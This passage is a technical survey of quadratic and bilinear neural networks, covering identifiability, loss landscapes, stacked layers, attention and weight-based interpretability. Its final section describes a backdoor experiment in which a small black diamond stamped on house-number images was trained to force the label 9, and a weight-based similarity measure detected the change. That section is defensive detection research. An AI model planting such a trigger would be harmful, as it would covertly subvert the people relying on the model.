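| Network might represent every set of quadratic forms | at least 147,745 |
| Proof of no spurious valleys by Venturi and colleagues | at least 295,296 |

The usual width is thus too large for these uniqueness theorems and too small for the landscape theorem. The uniqueness bounds depend strongly on the number of outputs. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove uniqueness for almost all weights when the network has at least as many outputs as hidden units and its width is between d + 1 and d(d − 1)/2, which is 294,528 for 768 inputs. Their theorem would cover a network with 3,072 squared units if it also had 3,072 outputs.

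*Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) also proves that a tensor which meets Kruskal's condition with k terms cannot be the limit of tensors with fewer terms. A quadratic network with fewer than k units therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to such a target, unlike in the example with outputs 2x₁x₂ and x₁², where a network with too few units to match the target exactly could still come arbitrarily close.

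Bilinear layers need separate treatment because two of them can compute the same function even if their tensors differ. For instance, swapping l₁ and r₁ changes p₁ ⊗ l₁ ⊗ r₁ but not the function. Uniqueness results for ordinary CP decompositions reach much larger widths. One that Domanov and De Lathauwer cite covers almost all complex-valued decompositions with up to about 196,000 terms at this size. But that theorem assumes that the unsymmetrized tensor is known, so it does not show that the function of a layer with 3,072 bilinear units determines those units.

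Rewriting each bilinear unit as two squared units doesn't help either, because the two output weight vectors in each pair are parallel. This makes κ(P) equal to 1, so Kruskal's condition can never hold. The rotation freedom within each pair only corresponds to multiplying lᵢ and dividing rᵢ by the same number, which is a trivial change for a bilinear unit.

For narrow bilinear layers, a direct argument shows that the function determines the units. Suppose that the output vectors pᵢ are linearly independent, and that the 2k input vectors lᵢ and rᵢ are together linearly independent. Each unit then contributes a matrix of rank two, and a mixture of q units' matrices has rank 2q, so the only rank-two mixtures are multiples of single units' matrices. Any other layer with k units that computes the same function has the same set of mixtures, and therefore the same units. Each unit's matrix determines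 lᵢ and rᵢ up to order and scale, because a product of two weighted sums has only one factorization.

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this proves uniqueness for almost all weights when there are up to 384 bilinear units. With 3,072 units, the layer's 7 million weights still have to match 227 million coefficients, so a unique solution is plausible but not proved.

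## Stacked quadratic layers

A single layer of squared units computes only quadratic functions, however wide it is. Feeding its outputs into a second such layer gives polynomials of degree 4, and L layers give degree 2^L. Stacked layers are therefore far more expressive, but the argument behind most of the one-layer theorems no longer applies to them.

### From a quadratic form to a quartic

Let the first layer have outputs yₐ = xᵀBₐx, and let the second layer be a one-output quadratic network with matrix S. Together they compute

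f(x) = Σ Sₐᵦ(xᵀBₐx)(xᵀBᵦx),

where the sum runs over all pairs of first-layer outputs. In the simplest case, the first layer has the single output bx₁² + cx₂² and the second layer squares it:

(bx₁² + cx₂²)² = b²x₁⁴ + 2bc·x₁²x₂² + c²x₂⁴.

The one-layer proof relied on the output being linear in a single matrix, which made the loss convex in that matrix. Here the first-layer matrix B has diagonal entries b and c, and the output is quadratic in B. If B fits the target perfectly, so does −B, but their average is the zero matrix, whose output is always zero. The loss is therefore not convex in B.

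The loss is still convex in the coefficients of the quartic, but those coefficients are complicated functions of the weights. Massarenti and Mella (2025) write them out in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* for a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output. The coefficient of x₁⁴ has six terms, each a product of seven weights, compared with three weights per term in a network with one hidden layer.

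### Which polynomials a stack can compute

A quartic in 768 variables has about 14.6 billion coefficients, while two layers of 3,072 squared units have about 12 million weights, so such a network can compute only a tiny part of the space of quartics. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, studied which widths avoid this limitation. They call an architecture "filling" if, roughly, the functions it can compute have positive volume in the space of all polynomials of the right degree.

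For two inputs and one output, the smallest filling architecture with two hidden layers has two units in each. Its output has the form αs² + βst + γt², where s and t are the squares of two weighted sums of the inputs. Almost every quartic in two variables has this form, but x₁³x₂ does not, because flipping the sign of one weighted sum leaves the network's output unchanged, while any such flip would change x₁³x₂. The network can therefore approximate x₁³x₂ arbitrarily well but cannot compute it exactly. Kileel and colleagues prove that doubling all the hidden widths of a filling architecture lets it compute every polynomial exactly, so four units per hidden layer are enough here.

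They also prove that a single hidden layer with at most 2d − 2 units, at a fixed position, prevents every sufficiently deep network from filling its space, however wide the other layers are.

In their computed examples, the widths of the smallest filling architectures rose and then fell, and they conjectured that this always happens. Dao and Rodriguez (2026) refuted the conjecture in *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* with a network that has two inputs, one output and hidden widths 3, 4, 5, 4, 6 and 4. It computes polynomials of degree 64, which have 65 coefficients. A computer calculation shows that the network can vary all 65 independently, while removing a unit from any layer leaves at most 63.

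Splitting the network in two shows why the widths can't dip any further in the middle. If the fourth hidden layer had three units, the part below it would produce three polynomials of degree 8 in two variables, with 27 coefficients in total. The part above would compute a quartic in three variables, with 15 coefficients. Three of these 42 numbers are redundant because each of the three units can be rescaled without changing the function, which leaves at most 39. Dao and Rodriguez prove that the conjecture holds for networks with up to two hidden layers. Even at the depth of their counterexample, the other 12 minimal architectures follow the conjectured pattern.

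### What happens to the landscape theorems

With one layer, fixed output weights and enough units, every point of zero gradient is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. This fails for stacked layers at any width. Take one input and one unit in each of two layers, so that the network computes u²w⁴x⁴, and let the target be x⁴. The loss is proportional to

(1 − u²w⁴)².

Wherever w = 0, the gradient and all the second derivatives are zero. If u is not zero, changing w lowers the loss, but only in proportion to w⁴. Gradient flow starting from u = 1 and w = 0.01 takes about 625 units of time to leave this flat region, compared with about one unit in the one-layer problem with loss (1 − w²)².

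Weight decay makes the origin a bad local minimum, as in a single layer with trainable output weights, even though the final output weight here is fixed at 1. With the penalty 0.1(u² + w²), the loss is 1 at the origin and rises in every direction, but it is only 0.2 at u = w = 1. The origin is a strict local minimum in wider stacks too. Du and Lee's theorem, which allows weight decay, therefore has no direct counterpart for stacked layers.

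Kileel and colleagues show more generally that if an architecture is not filling, some convex loss has arbitrarily bad local minima over the functions the network can compute. As with the similar result for several outputs, real data might never produce such a loss.

Kazemipour and colleagues make the most direct attempt to extend the landscape theorems to stacked layers. Each layer of their network squares a set of weighted sums, then applies a trainable linear map and passes the outputs to the next layer. Their deep theorem doesn't use the extra input ‖x‖² that solved the sign problem for one layer. They use it only for networks with a single quadratic layer, where they also extend this approach to m outputs and k ≥ md. Their proof of that extension treats each group of d units as a separate one-output problem, but every unit also feeds the other outputs, and they don't explain why they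 can ignore this.

For stacked layers, they instead apply their other one-layer remedy, the penalty that favours perpendicular vectors, to a matrix built from each layer's weights. They state that every point of zero gradient then either is a global minimum or has a direction of negative curvature. The proof is by induction, starting from a version of the one-layer result for several outputs, so it has the same gap as that version. If the first layer passes on enough different quadratic forms, the quartic is a quadratic form in the products xᵢxⱼ, and the one-layer argument applies with these products as inputs.

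Even if the proof is sound, the theorem's setting is very different from ordinary training. With d inputs, a network with two quadratic layers must pass d² numbers from the first layer to the second, or 589,824 when d is 768. With L layers, the last layer must receive d^(2^(L−1)) numbers. Kazemipour and colleagues call this growth prohibitive and note that training such a network is equivalent to linear regression on all products of 2^L inputs. A convex method could therefore find the same solution.

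In their experiments, they trained networks with two quadratic layers to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits from 11 inputs per image, using about 1,500 images per pair. The theorem requires 121 numbers between the layers, but training reached the global minimum with far fewer, which they say their theory does not explain.

Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) describe another easy case in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*. If the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, one can usually leave all the lower layers at random values and fit only the output weights, which is a convex problem. They add that a network this large will overfit in any reasonable scenario.

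### How hard is it to learn a deep quadratic network?

The same 2014 paper shows that, under an assumption from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn all quadratic networks with about log d layers and about d squared units. This holds even if the labels come from such a network and the algorithm may return any kind of predictor. It holds because these networks can approximate networks of sigmoid units so closely that the hardness of learning sigmoid networks carries over to them.

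If the depth L is constant, one can list all products of up to 2^L inputs and run a linear regression on them. This takes time polynomial in d, but the time grows very quickly with depth. With 100 inputs, there are 4.4 million products of degree 4 (two layers) and about 330 billion of degree 8 (three layers).

Livni and colleagues also give a more practical algorithm, which builds a network one unit at a time. For a single quadratic layer and the squared error, each new unit points along the leading eigenvector of Σ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, the matrix used in the landscape proof to identify which new neurons would help. The algorithm then refits the output weights. To get within ε of the best network with k units of bounded weight, it needs a number of units proportional to k²/ε. In a test on detecting pedestrians in images, a network of 40 such units had a slightly lower error than the same network trained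 by stochastic gradient descent.

The algorithm can be extended to some cubic polynomials, a subclass of the functions that deeper networks can compute. Each step must then find the best product of three weighted sums, which is a hard tensor problem. A rough approximation is good enough, but with it the algorithm needs about 2d times as many steps.

None of this explains how gradient descent could learn a deep network efficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, prove that a variant of it can do so for certain targets built up in stages. Their networks have skip links, which pass the outputs of early layers directly to later ones, and the final output is a weighted sum of contributions from all layers after the first. They give this example of a target:

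x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

A student should first learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and then use it to build the small degree-8 term. But if only the lower layer trains, it fits the best quartic approximation to the whole target. That might be (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which wrongly mixes in x₃. If later layers train at the same time, they gradually fit the degree-8 term, so training no longer pushes the lower layer to approximate it, and the lower layer's features improve. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. They prove that the error in a lower layer's features shrinks in proportion to the size of the first contribution that the network has not yet learned.

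With a number of examples and steps polynomial in d and 1/ε, the student reaches any desired error ε. The theorem has strict conditions:

- The number of layers grows more slowly than log log d. For a million inputs, log log d is only about 2.6, so the theorem covers many layers only in the limit.
- Each layer contributes much less to the target than the one before.
- The teacher's layers narrow quickly, to at most about d^(1/2^ℓ) units in layer ℓ. For a million inputs that means about 32 units in the second layer and six in the third.
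- The teacher's weight matrices are well conditioned, meaning that they don't stretch some directions far more than others.
- The inputs are Gaussian or come from certain similar distributions.

The first layer isn't trained and only squares each input. Training also differs from ordinary stochastic gradient descent in that it keeps some random matrices fixed, limits the squares of very large values and adds penalties that tie a wide set of units to a narrower one.

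Allen-Zhu and Li prove that kernel methods, and networks with a single hidden layer whose units apply polynomials of degree 2^L, need a number of training examples or steps that grows faster than any power of d. They also argue that layer-by-layer training fails, but they support this with examples like the one above and experiments on image classifiers, not a proof. In moderately wide networks, training one layer at a time stopped improving test accuracy after about three layers, while training all layers together continued to improve it.

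The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier hardness result, which concerns much deeper networks and allows any distribution of inputs.

Layer-by-layer training works for some hierarchical targets. In *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023) study targets that apply a polynomial of degree q to a single hidden feature, which is itself a polynomial of degree s in d Gaussian inputs. For a large class of such features, a three-layer network trained one layer at a time needs about d^s examples, while kernel methods need about d^(sq). With 100 inputs and s = q = 2, the network needs about 10,000 examples and kernel methods need about 100 million, ignoring constants. The first stage of training recovers the hidden feature. Earlier work had covered only quadratic features, and *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features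 with Three-Layer Networks* (2024) extends the approach to several features at once. These networks don't consist only of squared units, so the results are stronger evidence for learning in stages in general than for how quadratic stacks behave.

### When a deep network's function determines its weights

Identifiability carries over to stacked layers better than the landscape theorems do. A network is finitely identifiable if, for almost all weights, only finitely many choices of weights compute the same function, not counting reordering and rescaling of the units. Usevich and colleagues prove that a deep network is finitely identifiable if every pair of consecutive weight matrices is, when treated as a network with one hidden layer. The test for each pair replaces its number of inputs with the smallest width anywhere up to that point.

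For squared units, the condition holds whenever the widths never increase from one layer to the next, every hidden layer has at least two units and there are at least two outputs. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) had already covered networks whose layers all have the same width. With only one output, the last hidden layer has the same rotation freedom as a one-output quadratic network, so the theorem requires that layer's units to take third or higher powers.

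The widths may also grow again after a narrow layer. If that layer has b units, later hidden layers can have up to b(b − 1)/2 units (4,950 for b = 100), as long as the widths never decrease from there up to the output. But a layer with more than b(b + 1)/2 squared units directly after a layer of b units is never identifiable.

"Finitely many" may still be more than one. Usevich and colleagues give an example with the two outputs

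(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)².

Two networks with stacked quadratic layers can have different first-layer features and still compute the same outputs. One network squares x₁ and x₂, then squares the sum and the difference of the results, which gives (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². The other starts with (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². Half their sum is x₁² + x₂², and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. Squaring these gives (x₁² + x₂²)², which is the first output, and 4x₁²x₂², which can be subtracted from the first output to give the second. In both networks, each pair of consecutive layers is unique when considered alone.

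This example uses special weights. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that there is only one solution for almost all weights. Massarenti and Mella prove this for networks with at least two outputs, if the units in each hidden layer raise their input to a power of at least 2w − 1, where w is the layer's width. For a layer of two units the power must be at least 3, so the theorem does not cover squared units in layers of two or more.

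The results also don't cover the usual shape of a transformer layer, which expands 768 inputs to 3,072 hidden units and projects them back to 768 numbers before the next layer. If one such layer with squared units directly follows another, the matrix connecting their hidden units has rank at most 768. Such matrices have zero volume among all 3,072 × 3,072 matrices, so a theorem about almost all weights may fail for every one of them. The 768 numbers in between are not identifiable, because applying any invertible matrix to them and undoing it in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged.

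### Predicting the solution that training finds

No known result predicts the course of training for stacked layers, as some results do for one layer. The function a stacked network currently computes does not determine how training will change it, which is also true of networks with several outputs. For each hidden unit, gradient flow without weight decay still conserves the squared length of the input weights minus twice the squared length of the output weights. This restricts the path training can take but does not determine it.

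Weight decay on a stack is also no longer equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty. In the stack that computes u²w⁴x⁴, the smallest value of u² + w² that produces the function cx⁴ is about 1.89c^(1/3). Making c eight times larger therefore doubles the penalty, whereas with one layer and a fixed output weight the penalty grows eightfold. The stack's penalty is not convex, nor is the penalty for one layer with trainable output weights. The proof of the exact test-error formula for a wide one-layer network relies on a convex problem, so it does not extend to stacks. The sample sizes proved for hierarchical targets are upper bounds. Allen-Zhu and Li's bound is a power of d, but their main theorem does not specify the exponent.

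## Attention and the bilinear transformer

A transformer represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of d numbers. Feed-forward layers transform each vector separately, and attention layers move information between tokens. In a bilinear transformer, the feed-forward layers are bilinear, and in the fullest version the attention layers also compute polynomials. Training an attention layer again largely means choosing a matrix, so part of the theory of quadratic networks applies to it.

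### Attention scores as a bilinear form

An attention head gives every pair of tokens a score, which determines how much information one takes from the other. It has two d by k matrices, Q and K, where k is the head size. The score of token i for token j is the dot product of the "query" Qᵀxᵢ and the "key" Kᵀxⱼ:

(Qᵀxᵢ)·(Kᵀxⱼ) = xᵢᵀAxⱼ, with A = QKᵀ.

This is a bilinear form whose matrix A has rank at most k. A head might have k = 64 in a model with d = 768. Unlike the network matrix S, A need not be symmetric, because the form takes two different vectors. If A has a single 1 in row 1, column 2, and zeros elsewhere, the score is the first entry of xᵢ times the second entry of xⱼ, so swapping the tokens usually changes the score.

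Standard attention passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Token i then receives the weighted sum of the vectors Vxⱼ, where V is another matrix. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights, which gives

Σⱼ (xᵢᵀAxⱼ)Vxⱼ,

a cubic polynomial in the inputs. Bilinear attention multiplies two scores with different matrices, which gives degree 5.

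*On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) defines a bilinear transformer as a stack of alternating bilinear and linear attention layers. One pair of these layers computes a polynomial of degree 6, and 12 pairs reach degree 6¹², or about 2.2 billion.

### Weight decay on queries and keys

Weight decay on Q and K acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on A, much as it does on the matrix of a quadratic network. For a given A, the smallest value of ½(‖Q‖² + ‖K‖²) is the nuclear norm of A. For example, if Q and K are single numbers with product a, the smallest value is |a|, which occurs when Q and K have the same absolute value. In general, the minimum requires QᵀQ = KᵀK.

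Training moves toward this balance by itself. Suppose that the loss depends on Q and K only through A, and that weight decay adds (λ/2)(‖Q‖² + ‖K‖²). Under gradient flow, the data change QᵀQ and KᵀK at the same rate, so their contributions cancel in the difference D = QᵀQ − KᵀK. What remains is

dD/dt = −2λD.

The difference therefore shrinks exponentially, whatever the data and the rest of the network. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that the loss with weight decay then approaches the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty, provided the weights stay bounded. It also proves that the local minima of the two losses correspond if A is limited to rank k in both. The same applies to V, which is normally also a product of two matrices.

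This theorem requires only a differentiable loss, so it applies to a head inside a full transformer. But it doesn't establish whether training reaches a good minimum. It also doesn't apply to the feed-forward layers, which combine L and R through an entrywise product instead of a matrix product.

Language models usually train with AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately and applies weight decay outside the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues can relate AdamW to the theorem only under simplifying assumptions, but their experiments show a similar effect. In language models with 125 million parameters, stronger weight decay on the attention layers clearly lowered the rank of A, but did not always improve perplexity (lower is better). With weight decay of 0.25 on the feed-forward layers, perplexity was 11.63 without weight decay on attention, 11.52 at 0.1 and 11.58 at 0.25. In Llama 2,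 a model with 7 billion parameters, the average of ‖Q‖² and ‖K‖² almost equals the nuclear norm of A in every head, as the theorem predicts for balanced weights.

Balanced weights don't imply a low rank, however. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also finds that more weight decay lowers the rank of attention matrices in a model with about a billion parameters, but that the default strength of 0.1 leaves them close to full rank. So the penalty at ordinary settings can be too weak to make A low-rank.

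### An attention head with a predictable spectrum

*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact theory of wide quadratic networks to one softmax attention head. The head uses the same matrix W for queries and keys, so its score matrix is S = WWᵀ, and its value matrix is fixed to the identity. The labels come from a teacher of the same form, with a matrix T of rank r and noise in its scores. Each of the n training sequences consists of N independent standard Gaussian tokens. The loss and the large-d limit are the same as for quadratic networks, and N stays finite.

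The trained matrix has the same form as in a quadratic network, except for an overall factor η:

η(T + δZ − εI)₊.

As before, δZ is random noise and weight decay lowers every eigenvalue, here by ε. The softmax changes the equations for η, δ and ε but not the form of the solution. The result is the same for every head size k that is at least the rank of this matrix.

The softmax matters even less when the head fits the training data exactly, because one can then undo it. Adding the same constant to all the scores in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. Since the scores are symmetric, the constant must be the same for every row. Of the N(N+1)/2 different scores in a sequence, the output therefore determines all but one constant, which gives

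N(N+1)/2 − 1

linear equations for S. An example for a quadratic network gives one equation. The formulas that Boncoraglio and colleagues derive for the sample thresholds are the ones for quadratic networks divided by this number.

With two tokens per sequence, the number is 2. For the earlier teacher with d = 100 and r = 20, a head trained on noiseless labels with vanishing weight decay recovers T from about 1,280 sequences instead of 2,560 examples. T is the only exact fit to the data beyond about 1,700 sequences instead of 3,400 examples.

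Boncoraglio and colleagues present their main results as claims with a sketch of a proof, and they checked the stability condition behind them numerically. In simulations with 100 inputs, two tokens and head sizes of 75 and 100, the Adam optimizer reached the predicted test errors. The eigenvalues in runs with 200 inputs also matched the predictions. Adam therefore seems to find the global minimum in this setting, although there is no proof that it must.

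The paper also compares this head with one that trains S directly, with a penalty on its squared entries. The second head can represent more functions, since S may have negative eigenvalues. But for a teacher of rank d/20, the head that trains W had a lower test error at every sample size, with the best penalty for each method. For teachers whose eigenvalues follow a power law, the part of the error that more data can remove falls with the same exponent as in quadratic networks. This last result assumes that the equations also hold when n is not proportional to d².

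The predicted spectra have a broad bulk of noise and a few large outliers, and resemble those in real transformers. This is weak evidence for the theory, since real heads use separate Q and K and train on text. The tied head cannot compute the asymmetric score in the example above, although Boncoraglio and colleagues don't expect untied heads to behave very differently.

Real heads are also usually much narrower than their inputs. Girardin and colleagues conjecture that their scaling laws for narrow quadratic networks hold for tied heads of any size, though they don't claim that the exponents apply to realistic deep networks. If the conjecture is right, a smaller head size could limit overfitting as weight decay does.

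### Which attention weights the function determines

*Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) studies which weights of linear attention compute the same function. For one head and at least two tokens, the function determines A and V up to multiplying A by a nonzero number and dividing V by it, unless A and V both have rank one or the function is zero.

The proof compares polynomials. If only token 1 is nonzero, its output is (x₁ᵀAx₁)Vx₁, a quadratic polynomial times a vector of linear ones. Polynomials factor uniquely, so this product determines V and the symmetric part of A up to scale. The terms (x₁ᵀAx₂)Vx₂ then determine the rest of A.

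A does not determine Q and K uniquely, because replacing Q with QC and K with K(C⁻¹)ᵀ leaves A unchanged for any invertible k by k matrix C. An individual column of Q therefore has no meaning of its own, just as an individual neuron has none in a one-output quadratic network.

For almost all weights in a stack of linear attention layers without feed-forward layers, only three kinds of weight change leave the network's function the same: changes to Q and K that preserve their product, a rescaling within each layer, and an invertible matrix between layers that the next layer undoes. This result requires at least three tokens and inner layers of equal width. With a softmax, only the first and third kinds remain. Henry and colleagues prove the softmax result for one layer and conjecture it for deeper stacks, with numerical support from two-layer networks.

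They leave several heads per layer as an open problem. Without a softmax, two heads can mix as well as swap places, because

(xᵢᵀA₁xⱼ)V₁xⱼ + (xᵢᵀA₂xⱼ)V₂xⱼ = (xᵢᵀ(A₁ + A₂)xⱼ)V₁xⱼ + (xᵢᵀA₂xⱼ)(V₂ − V₁)xⱼ.

A narrow head usually cannot represent A₁ + A₂, because the sum may have twice the rank of either matrix. A small head size can therefore help make individual heads identifiable.

Linear attention also has a training guarantee. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, consider tasks in which each token's label is a sum of effects from all tokens in the sequence, where each effect depends only on the two tokens involved. They prove that gradient flow on one linear attention layer reaches zero training error if, for each token in the vocabulary, the sequences containing it vary enough in how often the other tokens occur.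 They also prove that, with sufficiently varied training data, the layer works on sequences of other lengths.

The guarantee applies to the squared error and requires as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. With 50,000 tokens, the matrix A alone would have 2.5 billion entries.

### Learning quadratic functions from a prompt

The results on attention so far leave out the feed-forward layers. Sun and colleagues analyse both kinds of layer together on an in-context learning task. Each prompt contains n examples of an unknown function and a new input, the query, and the transformer must predict the function's value at the query without changing its weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the functions are quadratic polynomials with random coefficients.

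Linear attention alone fails at this task, however many layers it has. The example tokens do not attend to the query, and each layer transforms the query's vector linearly, with coefficients that depend only on the examples. The prediction is therefore a linear function of the query plus a constant, and it can be no more accurate than the best function of that form.

One bilinear layer before the attention layer solves this problem. It computes a vector φ(x) that contains a constant, all the inputs and all products of two inputs. The target is linear in φ(x), so the attention layer can predict

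(1/n) Σ φ(x_query)ᵀΓφ(xᵢ)yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of example i and Γ is a fixed matrix. This equals the result of one step of gradient descent, from zero, in a regression on the features φ. For many inputs, the squared error is about d²/(2n) of the target's average square. (Sun and colleagues give this figure for the error itself, which seems to be a slip.)

For d = 100, φ has 5,151 entries. A prompt of about 50,000 examples reduces the error to about 10%, whereas full regression could recover the function exactly from 5,151 noiseless examples.

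The prediction is also linear in the labels, as in a kernel method, so this algorithm doesn't favour low-rank functions. If the target were the square of a single neuron, the algorithm would need just as many examples, while a trained wide quadratic network could recover the target from about 200. Training a bilinear network on data and running a trained bilinear transformer on a prompt are therefore different learning problems and require different numbers of examples.

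If a single block of one bilinear and one attention layer has vectors too short to hold all the features in φ, its loss is at least the number of missing features, however long the prompt. The same bound holds if the bilinear layer is replaced with any other feed-forward layer. A deep bilinear transformer can avoid this bound with shorter vectors by updating the coefficients of only some products in each block. Sun and colleagues construct one with vectors of length 2d + 1, or 201 for d = 100. Each block updates the coefficients of the products with one particular input, so updating them all once takes 100 blocks.

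Their experiments are consistent with this. With four inputs, φ has 15 entries, but trained bilinear transformers with vectors of length 12 learned the task, and deeper ones did better. On cubic functions, a version whose bilinear layers could read only the original inputs did much worse than one whose layers could also use earlier products.

These theorems show what the weights can compute, but not that training finds such weights. Sun and colleagues analyse a two-step procedure that starts with attention weights of the right form, finds the best bilinear layer, and then finds the best attention weights. They assume that each step finds an exact minimum, but don't prove that gradient descent reaches it.

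### What a full language model adds

Most of these results leave out several components of a full bilinear transformer. Adding some of these components invalidates a step in a proof, while adding others only requires a new calculation.

| Component | What it breaks | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The uniqueness proof for deep attention | Landscape theorems for one layer |
| Normalization | Proofs that treat the whole network as a polynomial | Landscape theorems for one layer, with normalized vectors as inputs |
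| Several heads | Uniqueness, if the heads are wide and have no softmax | The nuclear-norm theorem, for each head |
| Several layers | Convexity in a single matrix | The nuclear-norm theorem, for each attention layer |
| Cross-entropy loss | No landscape theorem that allows smooth convex losses | The same theorems, but exact error formulas need a new calculation |
| Correlated tokens | The derivation of exact spectra and sample sizes | Landscape theorems, most of which allow any data |
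| Adaptive optimizers | The equation for S alone and the decay law for D | Results about where the minima are |

The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer adds its output. With a single bilinear layer, the residual stream only adds the input to the layer's output, so one can subtract the input from the labels. In a stack of layers, it mixes polynomials of different degrees. The uniqueness proof by Henry and colleagues requires a single degree, but they expect uniqueness to hold anyway. The construction by Sun and colleagues includes a residual stream.

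Normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size, and a deep bilinear network practically needs it. In a plain stack of six bilinear layers, an input that is 10% too large makes the output 1.1⁶⁴, or about 450, times too large. But dividing by a vector's length is not a polynomial operation. Some models also normalize queries and keys. Their scores then no longer depend on QKᵀ alone, and the nuclear-norm theorem doesn't apply.

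Adaptive optimizers such as Adam set each weight's step size using its past gradients. Rotating the neurons of a quadratic network into each other doesn't affect gradient descent, but it changes Adam's step sizes. Two networks with the same S can therefore compute different functions after one step of Adam.

Correlations between tokens are probably the biggest obstacle to applying the quantitative predictions to bilinear transformers. Boncoraglio and colleagues expect their results to hold for many non-Gaussian inputs, but they list their assumption that the data have no preferred directions as a limitation. The input distribution can even determine which of the teacher's eigenvectors a student keeps, as shown in the section on narrow networks.

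The landscape theorems that still hold in the table also require enough hidden units. A standard layer with hundreds of outputs has only about a hundredth of the hidden units that the general theorem requires.

### Bilinear transformers train well in practice

Despite these gaps, bilinear transformers seem to train about as well as ordinary ones. Among the language models of about 500 million parameters mentioned in the first section, the version with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of text than the standard version to reach a loss of 3.0. Almost all of this increase came from the attention layers.

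The 4% is uncertain. Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, and the training code had been tuned for softmax attention. In earlier runs with smaller models, the bilinear versions did much worse. The comparison also assumes both kinds of attention take the same time per step, although softmax attention ran faster because it had optimized code. The researcher who trained the models put the true difference between 15% worse and 10% better. These models normalized their vectors, queries and keys, so even they were not pure polynomials.

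Developers of such networks have also reported roughly equal losses in transformers up to the size of GPT-2. But they found that their networks stopped improving sooner than networks with ReLUs when trained for many passes over the same small dataset.

A good final loss is not evidence that training found a global minimum. Nobody knows the lowest loss a bilinear transformer could reach on text, and it isn't zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Training in the comparison above also stopped at a fixed loss, so the networks need not have been near any minimum, and each architecture could have been far from the lowest loss it could reach.

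Training can look successful even when it ends at a bad local minimum. In the earlier example of a teacher with eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5, a student that always outputs zero has a loss of 119. The bad minimum for three neurons reduces this by 78%, to 26.4. A reduction of 91% was possible, but only someone who knows the teacher can tell.

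## What the theory says about reading eigenvectors from bilinear weights

Interpretability researchers hope to understand bilinear layers from their weights alone. They usually choose an output direction, compute its interaction matrix and examine the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The theory of quadratic networks supports only some of the conclusions they draw from these eigenvectors.

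### The case for reading the weights

Sharkey made the original case in 2023, without experiments. Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, perhaps so many that nobody could list them all. Sharkey therefore proposed studying how a layer constructs its output features from its input features. In a ReLU layer, the effect of one input feature can depend on all the others present. In a bilinear layer, the output is a sum of effects that each involve at most two features. If three features are present, the sum has three effects of single features and three of pairs, and one can study each separately.

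Pearce and colleagues then examined trained networks, starting with image classifiers made of an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and an output matrix. The classifiers were trained on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each eigenvector corresponds to a pattern of pixels, so one can display it as an image. For the digit 5, the two leading eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero.

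The case for reading eigenvectors involves five claims:

1. The weights describe the layer exactly.
2. Trained interaction matrices have low rank.
3. Different training runs find the same eigenvectors.
4. The leading eigenvectors reflect the task.
5. The eigenvectors are the layer's own units of computation.

Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning, even though it is easy to read one into the images.

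### The weights describe the layer exactly

This claim is true by algebra. The formula xᵀBx gives the layer's output along the chosen direction for every input, even if training went badly or never took place. That includes inputs that no dataset contains, which can matter for safety.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this in a measure they call tensor similarity, which is the cosine similarity between two networks' outputs over standard normal inputs. It is computed from the weights, without running either network. For one-output quadratic networks with matrices S and S′, the inner product is 2 tr(SS′) + tr S · tr S′, which corresponds to the Gaussian distance in the section on narrow networks. The similarity is 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's, so different sets of neurons that compute the same function always score 1.

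They tested the measure on a hidden backdoor. They trained a bilinear network to read digits in photographs of house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond stamped on 10% of the images, which they relabeled as 9. The network then classified 96% of stamped images as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The table shows how clearly several measures separate copies of the network saved before and after the change. Each number is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

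| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on stamped images requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without the trigger and located it in the right output. But the test required copies of the model from before the backdoor was added, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detection more thoroughly than they identify the components responsible.

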